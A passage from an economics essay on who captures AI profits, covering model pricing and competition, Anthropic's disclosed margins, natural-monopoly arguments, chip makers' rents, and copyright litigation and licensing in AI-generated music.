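The leading models were also close to one another. Korinek and Vipra used a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. If one model scores Δ points more than another, the chance that people prefer its answer is

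1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024 the top model, from OpenAI, had 1,340 points and Google's best had 1,303, so OpenAI's model had a 55% chance of winning a comparison between the two. The fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, would beat OpenAI's about 42% of the time. For an ordinary request v₁ − v₂ was therefore small, and the price limit implies prices not far above cost.

Korinek and Vipra's evidence on prices fits this prediction. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Observers thought prices barely covered the leading companies' running costs, and Korinek and Vipra described the market as close to Bertrand competition. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after its founding. Meta gave its Llama models away, which cost it little because it earns money from advertising.

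Korinek and Vipra did not expect competition to last by itself. They find large economies of scale and scope in AI models, whose main inputs are computing power, data and talent. A company gains by spreading the cost of a training run over more users and by using the same model for many tasks, such as writing lyrics, computer code and letters. Korinek and Vipra worry that one company could come to dominate the market with a lead that nobody can close, and that companies which own several stages of production, from data centres to chatbots, could shut out rivals.

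### Prices in 2026

More recent evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy answers from most AI companies' models and switch between them by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the sales, prices and test scores of 358 model versions there from February 2024 to October 2026. Co-author Yukun Zhang also worked on the hollow-middle model.

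Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. At that rate, work that costs $10 today will cost 84 cents in two years. Companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Prices fall because customers move to newer models that offer more for the money. The typical frontier version loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue in the 12 weeks after its launch period, and a year later it has about 4% of that share left. Rivals' newer versions take about four-fifths of the share it loses.

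Revenue is nevertheless concentrated. The ten best-selling model versions took 88% of revenue in the median week, and in the latest quarter with complete data only three companies had more than 5% each. A company can hold its place for years, but only by replacing its models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the marketplace's revenue in early 2025, but after Anthropic released a newer version in February, the old one's share fell by three-quarters in a month.

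Model owners therefore have little time to recover the cost of a model. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, if 60% of revenue is left after running costs, a version needs to reach annualized sales of about three times its development cost within a month of its launch. For a $1 billion training run, that is about $3 billion a year.

Models keep their share longer in some uses than in others. A frontier version loses half of its share in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, while in translation Zhang and colleagues found no decline during the first year. They attribute most of the variation to how much customers in each use care about capability. Someone who enjoys talking to a character has less reason to switch when a model that is better at mathematics appears. This does not mean that the owner can raise the price, because role-players are also still satisfied with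 rivals' older models.

OpenRouter's figures measure how fast a model loses customers who can switch unusually easily. They do not include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use ChatGPT or Suno directly.

### How far behind the free models are

Open-weight models limit what model owners can charge for many uses, because any company can download one and sell access to it at little more than the cost of computing. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare prices from the spring of 2026. MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. At those prices, a 100,000-word novel would cost about 15 cents to generate with MiniMax and $3.33 with Claude. A reader would have to value the better prose at $3.18 or more to choose Claude.

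How far free models trail paid ones depends on the test. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from general benchmarks that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American open-weight model about six months. The research group Epoch AI (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

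A few more months in the lead can decide whether a model recovers its development cost. In the film example, suppose studios order 1,000 crowd scenes a month and the leader earns its $15,000 premium on each, or $15 million a month. The leader earns $45 million if a free model catches up after three months and $90 million if it takes six. If the leader's model cost $60 million to develop, only the six-month lead covers that cost. Even then, the remaining $30 million may not all be rent, because the company may also have paid for models that failed.

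These lags are for language models. A free video model could be much further behind, and in music the licences that leading specialists hold may matter as much as quality.

### Anthropic's accounts

If competition held prices at marginal cost, a model owner would have almost nothing left after paying for the computing its customers use. Anthropic disclosed its revenue and costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Kahn reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, so its gross margin, the share of revenue left after that cost, was about 85%. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

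Prices were therefore about seven times marginal cost, which is far from Bertrand competition. The margin formula that Zhang and colleagues use helps to explain how this can happen in a market with strong rivals:

(p − c) / p = 1 / (λ(1 − S) + χ)

Here p is the price, c is the marginal cost, and S is the company's share of the market. λ measures how readily customers leave when the price rises, and χ measures how much those who stay reduce their use. A large company can charge more because some customers who leave one of its models switch to another of its models. If λ is 1.87 and χ is zero, a company with 10% of the market sets a margin of 59%, and one with 27% sets a margin of 73%.

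Zhang and colleagues chose a price sensitivity of 1.87 because it reproduces the median margin they observed, so the match does not prove that the formula is right. When they measured how customers reacted to actual price changes, they got a lower sensitivity of 0.87, which would imply an impossible margin of more than 100%. Buyers may be more sensitive to price than that estimate suggests, or companies may keep prices below the most profitable level to grow.

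A high margin over marginal cost can still be mostly quasi-rent. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion in the same half-year on computing for research and future models. Of every $100 that customers paid, about $15 went to computing to serve them and about $60 to computing for research and future models, which left about $25 for salaries, other costs and profit. If rivals had forced Anthropic to cut its prices by a quarter, and customers had not bought more, its revenue would have covered its computing and almost nothing else. Anthropic could still have charged more for its existing models than they cost to run, but its revenue would not have covered the full cost of developing new ones.

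Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin was 11%, for an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Revenue grew 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow for Anthropic. He partly blames an impressive rival model from OpenAI and some unpopular Anthropic releases.

Anthropic's future profits also depend on its spending commitments. Kahn reports that it has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. The larger figure is about 11 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic offers discounts for multi-year contracts. As of June, customers had committed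 to buy $10.8 billion of its services, less than two months of revenue at that rate.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A company that charges several times its marginal cost attracts competitors, unless the industry's costs make competition wasteful. An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Here C is the cost of supplying a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities that two companies would supply. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure, because training is expensive and each answer is cheap to produce. They also argue that AI has a network effect, in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves, and becomes more popular. They want governments to consider regulating AI companies' prices or financing public alternatives.

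Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive but think the cost is small relative to the market. Using their figures of $1 billion for training and $5 billion for serving users, one company would spend $6 billion, while two companies of equal size would together spend $7 billion because each would train its own model. The second company would raise total costs by only 17%, in an industry whose largest company took in more than $13 billion in 2025.

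Anthropic's accounts weaken this argument because it spent about four times as much on computing for research as on serving its customers. If the same ratio held for the whole industry, serving users would cost $5 billion and research $20 billion. Two companies that each did all the research would together spend $45 billion, 80% more than the $25 billion one company would spend. The comparison is rough because Anthropic is growing quickly and is paying now for models it will sell to a larger market. But the cost of one training run clearly understates the cost of staying at the frontier.

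Goldstein and Salib make a better argument about what they call fast following, which means building an equally good model a few months later for much less money. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics point out that this figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too, and that other companies can now use DeepSeek's methods.

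Their explanation combines falling costs with diminishing returns. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability every eight months, so a $1 billion model could be matched for $125 million two years later. Doubling a model's performance also takes several orders of magnitude more computing, so a company with a tenth of the leader's budget may be only slightly behind. Three or four companies can therefore lead while many others compete just behind them. The companies just behind determine the price of the father's birthday song.

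Goldstein and Salib argue that network effects from users' data now matter less. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models mainly by letting them practise on problems in virtual environments, where software can check whether an answer is right. This argument is good for mathematics and programming, but software cannot check whether a song is moving. Suno trained its latest models partly on data about which songs its users preferred, which a new rival would not have. The network effect may therefore be stronger for models that make entertainment than for the general models that Goldstein and Salib discuss.

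They also argue that governments should tolerate modest market power, since the prospect of profit motivates companies to fund new models. A company that improves its model takes profit from rivals, which can tempt it to invest too much, but it also gives customers value they don't pay for, which leads it to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues lend the argument some support by estimating that the profit taken from rivals is about three-quarters as large as the customers' unpaid gain, so companies invest somewhat less than would be best for everyone. That estimate takes rivals' investment plans as fixed and ignores the political effects of concentrated profits.

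### Whether customers will find it hard to leave

Model owners have another way to keep prices up, which is to make leaving costly. If a customer would lose s by switching, the highest price becomes

p ≤ c + (v₁ − v₂) + s

Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion chatbot for a year. A rival's chatbot would be just as good for a new user, so v₁ − v₂ is zero, but it has no record of her conversations, and she would pay $8 a month to avoid starting again. If running the chatbot costs $2 a month, its owner can charge her up to $10. New users have no chat history to lose, however, and companies may attract them with low prices, which offset part of what the companies will later earn.

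Narayanan and Kapur expect such switching costs to determine who profits from AI. They think models themselves are almost ideal for price competition because several companies sell similar ones at similar costs, those companies can serve the whole world, and routing software lets customers change suppliers easily. They therefore expect the price of a model's output to approach its marginal cost in the long run.

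They support this with the history of six industries that needed huge investments, including railways, electricity and aviation. The companies that built the capacity rarely kept much of the value. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%. Telecom companies increased their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years around the late 1990s, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Cloud computing and advanced chipmaking were exceptions, because cloud companies made customers dependent on their services and advanced chipmaking is a near-monopoly.

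Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that AI companies with a net margin of 5% would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion in five years. This looks too pessimistic, because accountants normally spread the cost of data centres over several years and deduct it when they calculate net profit. A company with any net profit is therefore already recovering its investment.

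AI products are harder to replace than the models behind them. A business that uses an AI company's agents builds up stored documents, customised instructions and working habits around them, and an agent that has worked with every team may hold knowledge that nobody wrote down. Similar dependence has let enterprise software companies keep gross margins of 75% or more for decades. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) makes this argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which it says has 54% of the enterprise coding market. It argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that a better model would not displace Claude Code because the tool is so deeply built into the systems companies use to test and release software.

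Other evidence suggests that businesses look for alternatives. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant's client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The chief executive of another company, Mill, called the risk of customers moving to cheaper models "existential". Zhang and colleagues estimate that on OpenRouter, half of the eventual shift to a better option happens within about five and a half weeks of its appearance. Switching there takes one line of code, but customers still take time to test a new model on their own work.

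Garicano and Saa-Requejo are more sceptical about lock-in because a business usually keeps its data on its own servers and forbids the AI company to train on it, so the AI company cannot build up knowledge that rivals lack. They accept that coding may be an exception. Narayanan and Kapur answer that Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat AI companies as only sellers of models, although OpenAI already earns most of its revenue from ChatGPT. But they concede that corporate buyers will demand the right to move their data, and that Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for.

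Consumers who use AI for entertainment may be easier to keep as customers than businesses. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users attached to its personality protested until the company brought it back. This attachment resembles Adler's account of stars, in which fans stay with a performer they know, except that the user of an AI companion builds up a history with it that she shares with nobody. Narayanan and Kapur also note that buyers cannot easily judge the quality of writing, even after reading it, so they rely on reputation, as they do with lawyers. This weakens price competition between models that are about equally good.

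### Profits in implementation and chips

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect part of the value that model owners cannot keep to go to the organisations that use the models. They argue that a lack of intelligence is rarely what holds an organisation back. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, but more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day on those records and a quarter of it with patients. The hospitals had the technology but had not reorganised their work around it. Similarly, a studio that has rebuilt its production around generated scenes might keep more of the savings than the model's owner, as long as it can choose between several models.

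Garicano and Saa-Requejo also expect the companies that make AI's hardware to profit, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, already does. In its latest quarter it had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Net income was about 56% of revenue, and about 93% of revenue came from data centres. Nvidia's net income was roughly 35 times Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

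Nvidia deducts its research spending before it reports net income, so quasi-rent makes up a much smaller share of its profit than of a model owner's gross margin. Some of that profit rewards shareholders for the years when they could not know that demand for AI chips would arrive. The rest is rent from a shortage that rivals cannot quickly end. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips are set to use 60% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, in 2026 and about 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have multi-year contracts for that capacity, and a newcomer could not get the same terms in a reasonable time.

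The chip makers could apparently charge even more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observe that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of raising prices until demand matches supply, and they think the companies are giving up some profit now to help the market grow.

Model owners' money reaches Nvidia through the cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Smaller model owners are in the same position. Character.AI's computing bill was higher than what its users and advertisers paid, even in its best month.

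Commentators also disagree about how long the chip makers' rents will last. Narayanan and Kapur think new data centres and more efficient software will end the shortage of computing power. Google already makes its own AI chips, which Goldstein and Salib describe as a challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly. If chip prices fell, the marginal cost of generating a song or a film scene would fall too, and competition would push model owners to pass much of the saving on to users.

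Nvidia also has a reason to make models cheap. Models and chips are complements, as recordings and concert tickets are, so the use of free models creates demand for chips. According to an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Nvidia can offer powerful open-weight models at low cost because its main aim is to sell more chips, and this could push down Anthropic's prices.

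## What platforms and copyright holders can claim

Copyright holders and platforms, like chip makers, can take a share of a model owner's revenue. A song generator, for example, learns from recordings that labels own, and its potential listeners already pay streaming services. How much the model owner, the labels and the streaming services can each claim depends on what each could earn without the others.

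### Splitting the money from one product

Suppose a streaming service sells an add-on that lets fans remix songs. A label supplies the songs and a generator makes the remixes. After computing costs, the add-on brings in $12 million a month. Economists often assume, following the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, that the parties divide the gain from agreeing equally:

share of company i = dᵢ + (V − d_G − d_L − d_S) / 3

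V is the $12 million, and d is what the generator (G), the label (L) or the service (S) would earn if it walked away. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Millions of dollars a month | Training needs no permission | Training needs permission | Either ruling is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator earns without a deal | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Label earns without a deal | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Service earns without a deal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
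| Gain from agreeing | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| **Generator's share** | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| **Label's share** | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Service's share** | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

If training needs no permission, the generator can train on the label's recordings and sell its own songs for $5 million. The label can license its music to someone else, but competition from those songs leaves it with only $1 million. If training needs permission, the generator has nothing to sell without a deal, and its share falls from half to a sixth. The service gains $1 million, although the law on training doesn't concern it, because the generator can no longer threaten to sell songs on its own.

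While the courts are undecided, the generator and the label can both do reasonably well by settling, which also saves legal fees. If training needs permission and a second generator is just as good, the label and the service can earn the whole $12 million without the first generator. They will then keep about $6 million each, and neither generator will earn much above its costs.

### Training and fair use in US law

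*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that American courts have not settled which column applies. The dispute is about fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about that last factor in June 2025. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) describes both cases. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that downloading books from pirate sites was not. He dismissed the worry about competition from AI-written books by comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion,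 the largest known copyright payout in US history according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh 'Fair Use'*. The settlement equaled about 9% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

A copy normally harms an author's market by replacing her book. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria argued that a model trained on books can also harm it through market dilution, by helping people produce an endless supply of competing books, even if none of them resembles hers. He thought this would usually make training without permission unlawful. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors who sued had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to poor lawyering and notes that the authors did not get an early appeal of the ruling.

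Chhabria thought dilution by AI books would probably have little effect on sales of Agatha Christie but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. The study of AI-written novels that found falling revenue per human novel in seven of eight genres is the kind of evidence the plaintiffs lacked. But they would also have to connect the harm to the copying of their own books, since a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels might flood the romance market just as badly.

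Other judges may reject dilution altogether. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, points to a recent opinion by Pierre Leval, an appeals judge influential on fair use. Leval asks whether the new use gives the public a substitute for the original author's protected expression. A model that writes new romance novels doesn't, however many it writes. Cleary Gottlieb expected the opinion to guide the New York court handling the main cases against OpenAI.

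The only appeals court to rule on AI training so far sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on memos containing text copied from thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In September, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's software did not generate new text.

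Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling more broadly, as excluding fair use wherever people already sell licences for training data or are starting to. If other courts accepted that reading, each licence a label sold would strengthen its case against unlicensed companies. But the judges' summary of their reasons mentions only competition and similar purpose. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expect their opponents in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Suno would say that its songs are new works, whereas Ross's engine only returned existing works. The labels would answer that Suno, like Ross, competes with the companies whose material it used.

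### Who owns the music models, and who has licensed them

Independent specialists own most of the leading music models. Suno and Udio sell little else, while ElevenLabs, a speech company, has expanded into music. Google, a frontier developer, has its own music model, Lyria, and also owns YouTube. None of these companies started with a catalogue of recordings, so each has had to make deals with the three major labels or fight them in court.

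| | Universal | Warner | Sony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Suing | Settled and licensed in November 2025 | Suing |
| Udio | Settled and licensed in October 2025 | Settled and licensed in November 2025 | Had not settled by June 2026 |
| ElevenLabs | Licensed in September 2026 | None by September 2026 | None by September 2026 |

In return for Warner's licence, Suno agreed to retire all its earlier models, and it did so when it released v6 in September (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Suno now shares part of its revenue with Warner, BMG and Believe, a French company that distributes independent artists' music, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026).

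Udio made a larger concession when it settled with Universal. It stopped letting users download their songs, which keeps those songs off Spotify and out of the royalty pool. Universal's agreement with ElevenLabs covers a new service on which fans will remix and combine tracks by participating artists, according to Universal Music Group (2026). Remixes suit a label better than songs generated from scratch, because remixing a Taylor Swift song requires permission from the owner of the recording.

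A label has less power over training than over streaming because its catalogue is easier to replace. A streaming service without Universal's catalogue would lose subscribers who want particular songs. A model only has to learn what songs sound like, and Warner's pop records are about as useful for that as Universal's. Suno's chief executive says that its v6 model contains no data from Universal or Sony. If v6 sells as well as the older models did, Suno will have little reason to offer those two labels generous terms for future training.

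Suno still faces claims over its past training, and Universal and Sony also argue that it found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The labels' second suit against Suno covers 60,202 recordings on top of those in their 2024 suit. In its answer, Suno admitted that it had built its models from millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube, and it pleaded fair use (PayAuthors, 2026, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*).

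US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, and awards above $30,000 require proof of wilful infringement. If Suno lost the second suit and every recording counted separately, it would owe between $45 million and $9 billion, compared with the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company. A court might count an album as a single work, which would reduce both damages figures. At the end of October Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until a judge has ruled on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, 2026, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*). Outside the United States, Suno has already lost one case, to GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*).

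### How much of the money reaches artists

Under Suno's agreements, the labels decide how to divide the money among their artists. Neither Suno nor the labels have disclosed which artists agreed to take part. The musicians' union in the United States and Canada is suing Universal and Warner. Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* reports the union's argument that the labels broke their collective agreement by licensing recordings to two AI companies and not paying the musicians who played on them. Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit* reports that Warner has asked the court to dismiss the suit.

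The terms are unpublished, so this calculation is only rough. If a generator with Suno's $300 million of annual revenue paid a fifth of it to labels, they would receive $60 million. If the labels passed on 26%, the average royalty rate that the British regulator found in major-label contracts, performers would receive $15.6 million. Split equally among 10,000 artists, that is $1,560 each. If the labels instead divided it by streams, and the 100 biggest artists had half of the streams, those 100 would receive an average of $78,000 each and the others an average of $788. An artist who has not yet repaid her advance might receive nothing.

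If the money were divided by streams, stars would therefore get most of it, but the sums are tiny beside their other income. They could gain much more from remix services, where payment can follow the songs that fans choose. By contrast, Anthropic's settlement with authors paid about $3,000 a book, before lawyers' fees, for nearly 500,000 books, whether a book was a bestseller or had sold a few hundred copies. The settlement compensated authors for piracy and did not license future use of their books.

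### When a model depends on one work

A fairer division might pay each artist according to how much the model needed her work. Copyright law doesn't ask that question. It protects particular words, melodies and images but not style, so a model can imitate a novelist's manner without infringing. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a different test. An AI output would infringe on an existing work if the model could not have made it without that work in its training data. If C is the set of works in the training data and g(C) is everything a model can make from them, the outputs that infringe on work c are

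g(C) minus g(C without c)

Suppose novels lie on a line according to how far they depart from convention, and a model can write anything between the most and least conventional novels it has read. Suppose also that an output infringes on a novel if the model could not have written it without reading that novel. If the model has read novels at 0, 3, 4, 6 and 10, outputs between 6 and 10 infringe on the novel at 10, because without it the model could go no further than 6. Outputs between 0 and 3 likewise infringe on the novel at 0. Only outputs between 3 and 6, or 30% of the line, infringe on none of the novels.

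As the number of novels grows, the result depends on how often a very unusual one appears. If unusual novels become rare quickly, the two furthest out will be close together, perhaps at 13.9 and 14, and the model can reach nearly everything without either of them. Liang and Lu prove that in such fields the share of outputs that infringe on nobody approaches 100%, under some technical conditions on how the model combines works. If a breakthrough occasionally appears at 40 when the next novel is at 14, about two-thirds of the line depends on that one book, and its author keeps a strong claim. Liang and Lu suggest that literary fiction may be like this and genre fiction may not.

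This would protect pioneers, who are not always the stars. Liang and Lu support the idea that breakthroughs are rare with studies showing that a few films and artists earn most of the money. But very unequal earnings can also come from small differences in talent, as in Rosen's model, or from luck, as in Adler's. So a famous singer can sit in the crowded middle of the line, where a model could learn her style from many others. An avant-garde composer may have a strong claim to a model's outputs but earn little from it because few people want to buy them.

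An infringer could also exploit the test by publishing an AI imitation at 9.9 that joins the training data of the next model. The author at 10 could then claim only the outputs between 9.9 and 10, because the model could derive the rest from the imitation. Liang and Lu show that, in general, adding an infringing work to existing works enlarges what a model may freely make. If the novel at 9.9 is instead by a second human author, the two can sue together and claim the whole range from 6 to 10. A label or publisher that owned both books could claim that range without anyone else's agreement, so the test would favour owners of large catalogues over individual artists.

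Retraining a model without one book would usually cost far too much, so Liang and Lu suggest comparing models trained on different data. Suno's v6 could be used for such a comparison if it was really trained without anything from Universal. If it can make convincing songs in the style of Universal's artists, their recordings were not essential for imitating that style, and most of those artists would have no claim under the test.

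### Between free use and strong rights

Strong copyright may not make artists much better off, even if they can refuse to let AI companies use their work. Farboodi and colleagues model creators who choose how much effort to put into their work and sell it to one AI company, which combines all the works to answer users' requests. Nobody has a reason to create if the company can take the works for free, but even when it has to buy them, quality is only half of what would be best for society.

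A simplified version shows why. Suppose each unit of quality from a creator is worth $10 to the AI company, and producing k units costs her k²/2 dollars. The best amount is 10 units, because beyond that, each extra unit would cost her more to produce than it is worth to the company. But the company sets the price, and at $p a unit she produces p units. Its profit is (10 − p) × p, which is highest at $5, so she produces 5 units, half of the best amount.

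A creator is worse off when other creators' work resembles hers. If ten creators write alike, each one's work partly duplicates the others', so a unit might be worth only $4 to the company and the price falls to $2. Farboodi and colleagues call this information leakage, because a creator who sells her work also gives away part of what makes her colleagues' work valuable. They attribute underinvestment to both this similarity and the company's power as the only buyer. In the simplified version, the halving comes entirely from the single buyer, while similarity lowers the price. Several AI companies bidding for the same catalogue, as Suno and ElevenLabs may do, would therefore bring quality closer to the best level.

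The loss falls hardest on original creators. Conventional creators' works overlap, so much extra effort from them would never be worth paying for, and they work about as hard as they should. Original creators should work much harder than the company's price encourages them to, and in the model they cut their effort by nearly half.

Farboodi and colleagues propose a collective body between creators and AI companies, like the societies that license songs to radio stations. It would bargain for everyone at once, so nobody could undercut her colleagues. An AI company would pay a large fixed fee for access and a small one for each additional work, which would let it train on as much as it liked. The body would then pay each creator

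(1 − τ) × R + γ × σ × C

R is the income a creator's works earned from use, τ is the tax rate on that income, σ is the works' originality score, C is the cost of making them, and γ sets the size of the bonus. With a 10% tax and γ at 0.5, a conventional star with $100,000 of usage income, an originality score of 0.1 and costs of $10,000 would get $90,500. A little-used composer with $50 of usage income, a score of 0.8 and costs of $1,000 would get $445. The star's net contribution would cover the net payments to about 24 such composers.

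The proposal moves money from stars to original artists, the opposite of what a division by streams does. It is only a sketch, because Farboodi and colleagues assume that the body knows everyone's originality and costs, although creators would have an incentive to exaggerate both. They worry that a majority of conventional creators would vote to abolish the bonus, and they suggest giving more votes to people whose work is unusual.

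### What platforms control

In the bargaining example, the service's share barely changes with the law because its subscribers stay whether or not there is a deal. The service also decides which tracks to recommend, which to label as AI-made and which to pay for. Deezer already keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. According to *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge* (Boles, 2026), YouTube announced on 4 December 2026 that it was excluding fully AI-made tracks from payouts from YouTube Music and Premium subscription revenue. The change does not cover advertising revenue.

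The effect of such a rule on human musicians depends on where the withheld money goes. Suppose a service with $100 million in revenue pays out 70% of it, and AI tracks get 5% of the plays.

| Millions of dollars | Human artists' rights holders | AI uploaders | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks earn the same as others | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 |
| AI tracks earn nothing, and the pool stays the same | 70 | 0 | 30 |
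| AI tracks earn nothing, and the pool shrinks | 66.5 | 0 | 33.5 |

If the pool stays the same, human musicians recover everything they had lost to dilution. If it shrinks, they gain nothing, and the service pays nothing for AI plays, which gives it a reason to recommend more AI music. The major labels are large enough to insist on a fixed pool in their contracts. Independent musicians have to rely on the labels' terms also applying to them.

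The word "fully" will also matter, because an uploader who sings one line over a generated track could argue that the rule no longer applies to it. A service can enforce the rule only as well as its detector works. Since listeners rarely notice AI tracks without a label, the service that decides which tracks count as fully AI-made also decides how much human musicians can earn from their music being human-made.

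Google is unusual in owning YouTube, a music model and some of the best general models. It can offer generated songs to its existing subscribers, and needs only the rights holders' consent or a favourable court ruling. Suno has to find its own customers or sell through companies that may become its rivals.

### The CISAC forecast

A 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy for CISAC forecast that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, assuming governments left the rules as they were. It projected that AI-made tracks would by then take about 20% of music streaming services' revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background tracks for films, advertisements and online videos.

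The streaming figure looks too high. AI tracks had 1% to 3% of Deezer's plays in 2026, so even at 3%, their share would have to grow nearly sevenfold in two years to match the forecast. If 85% of those plays are fraudulent, listening by real people would have to grow more than 40-fold. Services are also making it harder for AI tracks to earn royalties. The forecast counts revenue at risk without subtracting licence fees such as those Suno now pays. It also treats spending on AI music as money lost to human creators, although many Suno subscribers also pay for Spotify. On the other hand, play counts don't include anyone who leaves a streaming service for a generator. CISAC's members collect royalties for authors and composers and want governments to act, so they benefit from an alarming number.

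The projection for music libraries is more believable. Their customers want a track that suits a scene, don't care who wrote it and can generate one for pennies. On the stock-image site, which has similar customers, sales of human-made pictures fell by about a third within a year or so of the decision to admit AI images. If the forecast is right, a composer who earns $20,000 a year from libraries and $20,000 from streaming would lose $12,000 of the library income and $4,000 of the streaming income. A star who earns nothing from libraries would lose 20% of her streaming income, and she would be first to receive the licence fees that might replace it.

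## What concentrated AI profits would mean for the power of frontier developers

Labels, platforms and chip makers claim part of what a model owner earns from songs, books and films. The rest would give the owner power outside those markets only if it were large compared with what the biggest AI companies already earn and spend.

### How little music could add

Record companies worldwide took in $31.7 billion in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together, the two companies took in about 85% as much in three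 months as the whole recording industry did in a year. In the amended share-sale filing that Rijo describes, Anthropic puts its signed commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion, which equals about 28 years of recorded-music revenue at the 2025 level.

Suppose song generators took 25% of the recording industry's revenue, or $7.9 billion a year, and kept a third of it after paying for licences, distribution and computing. That $2.6 billion would equal about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue. A market ten times as large would yield $26 billion a year on the same assumptions, slightly less than the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in one quarter. Specialists such as Suno would also get some of that money.

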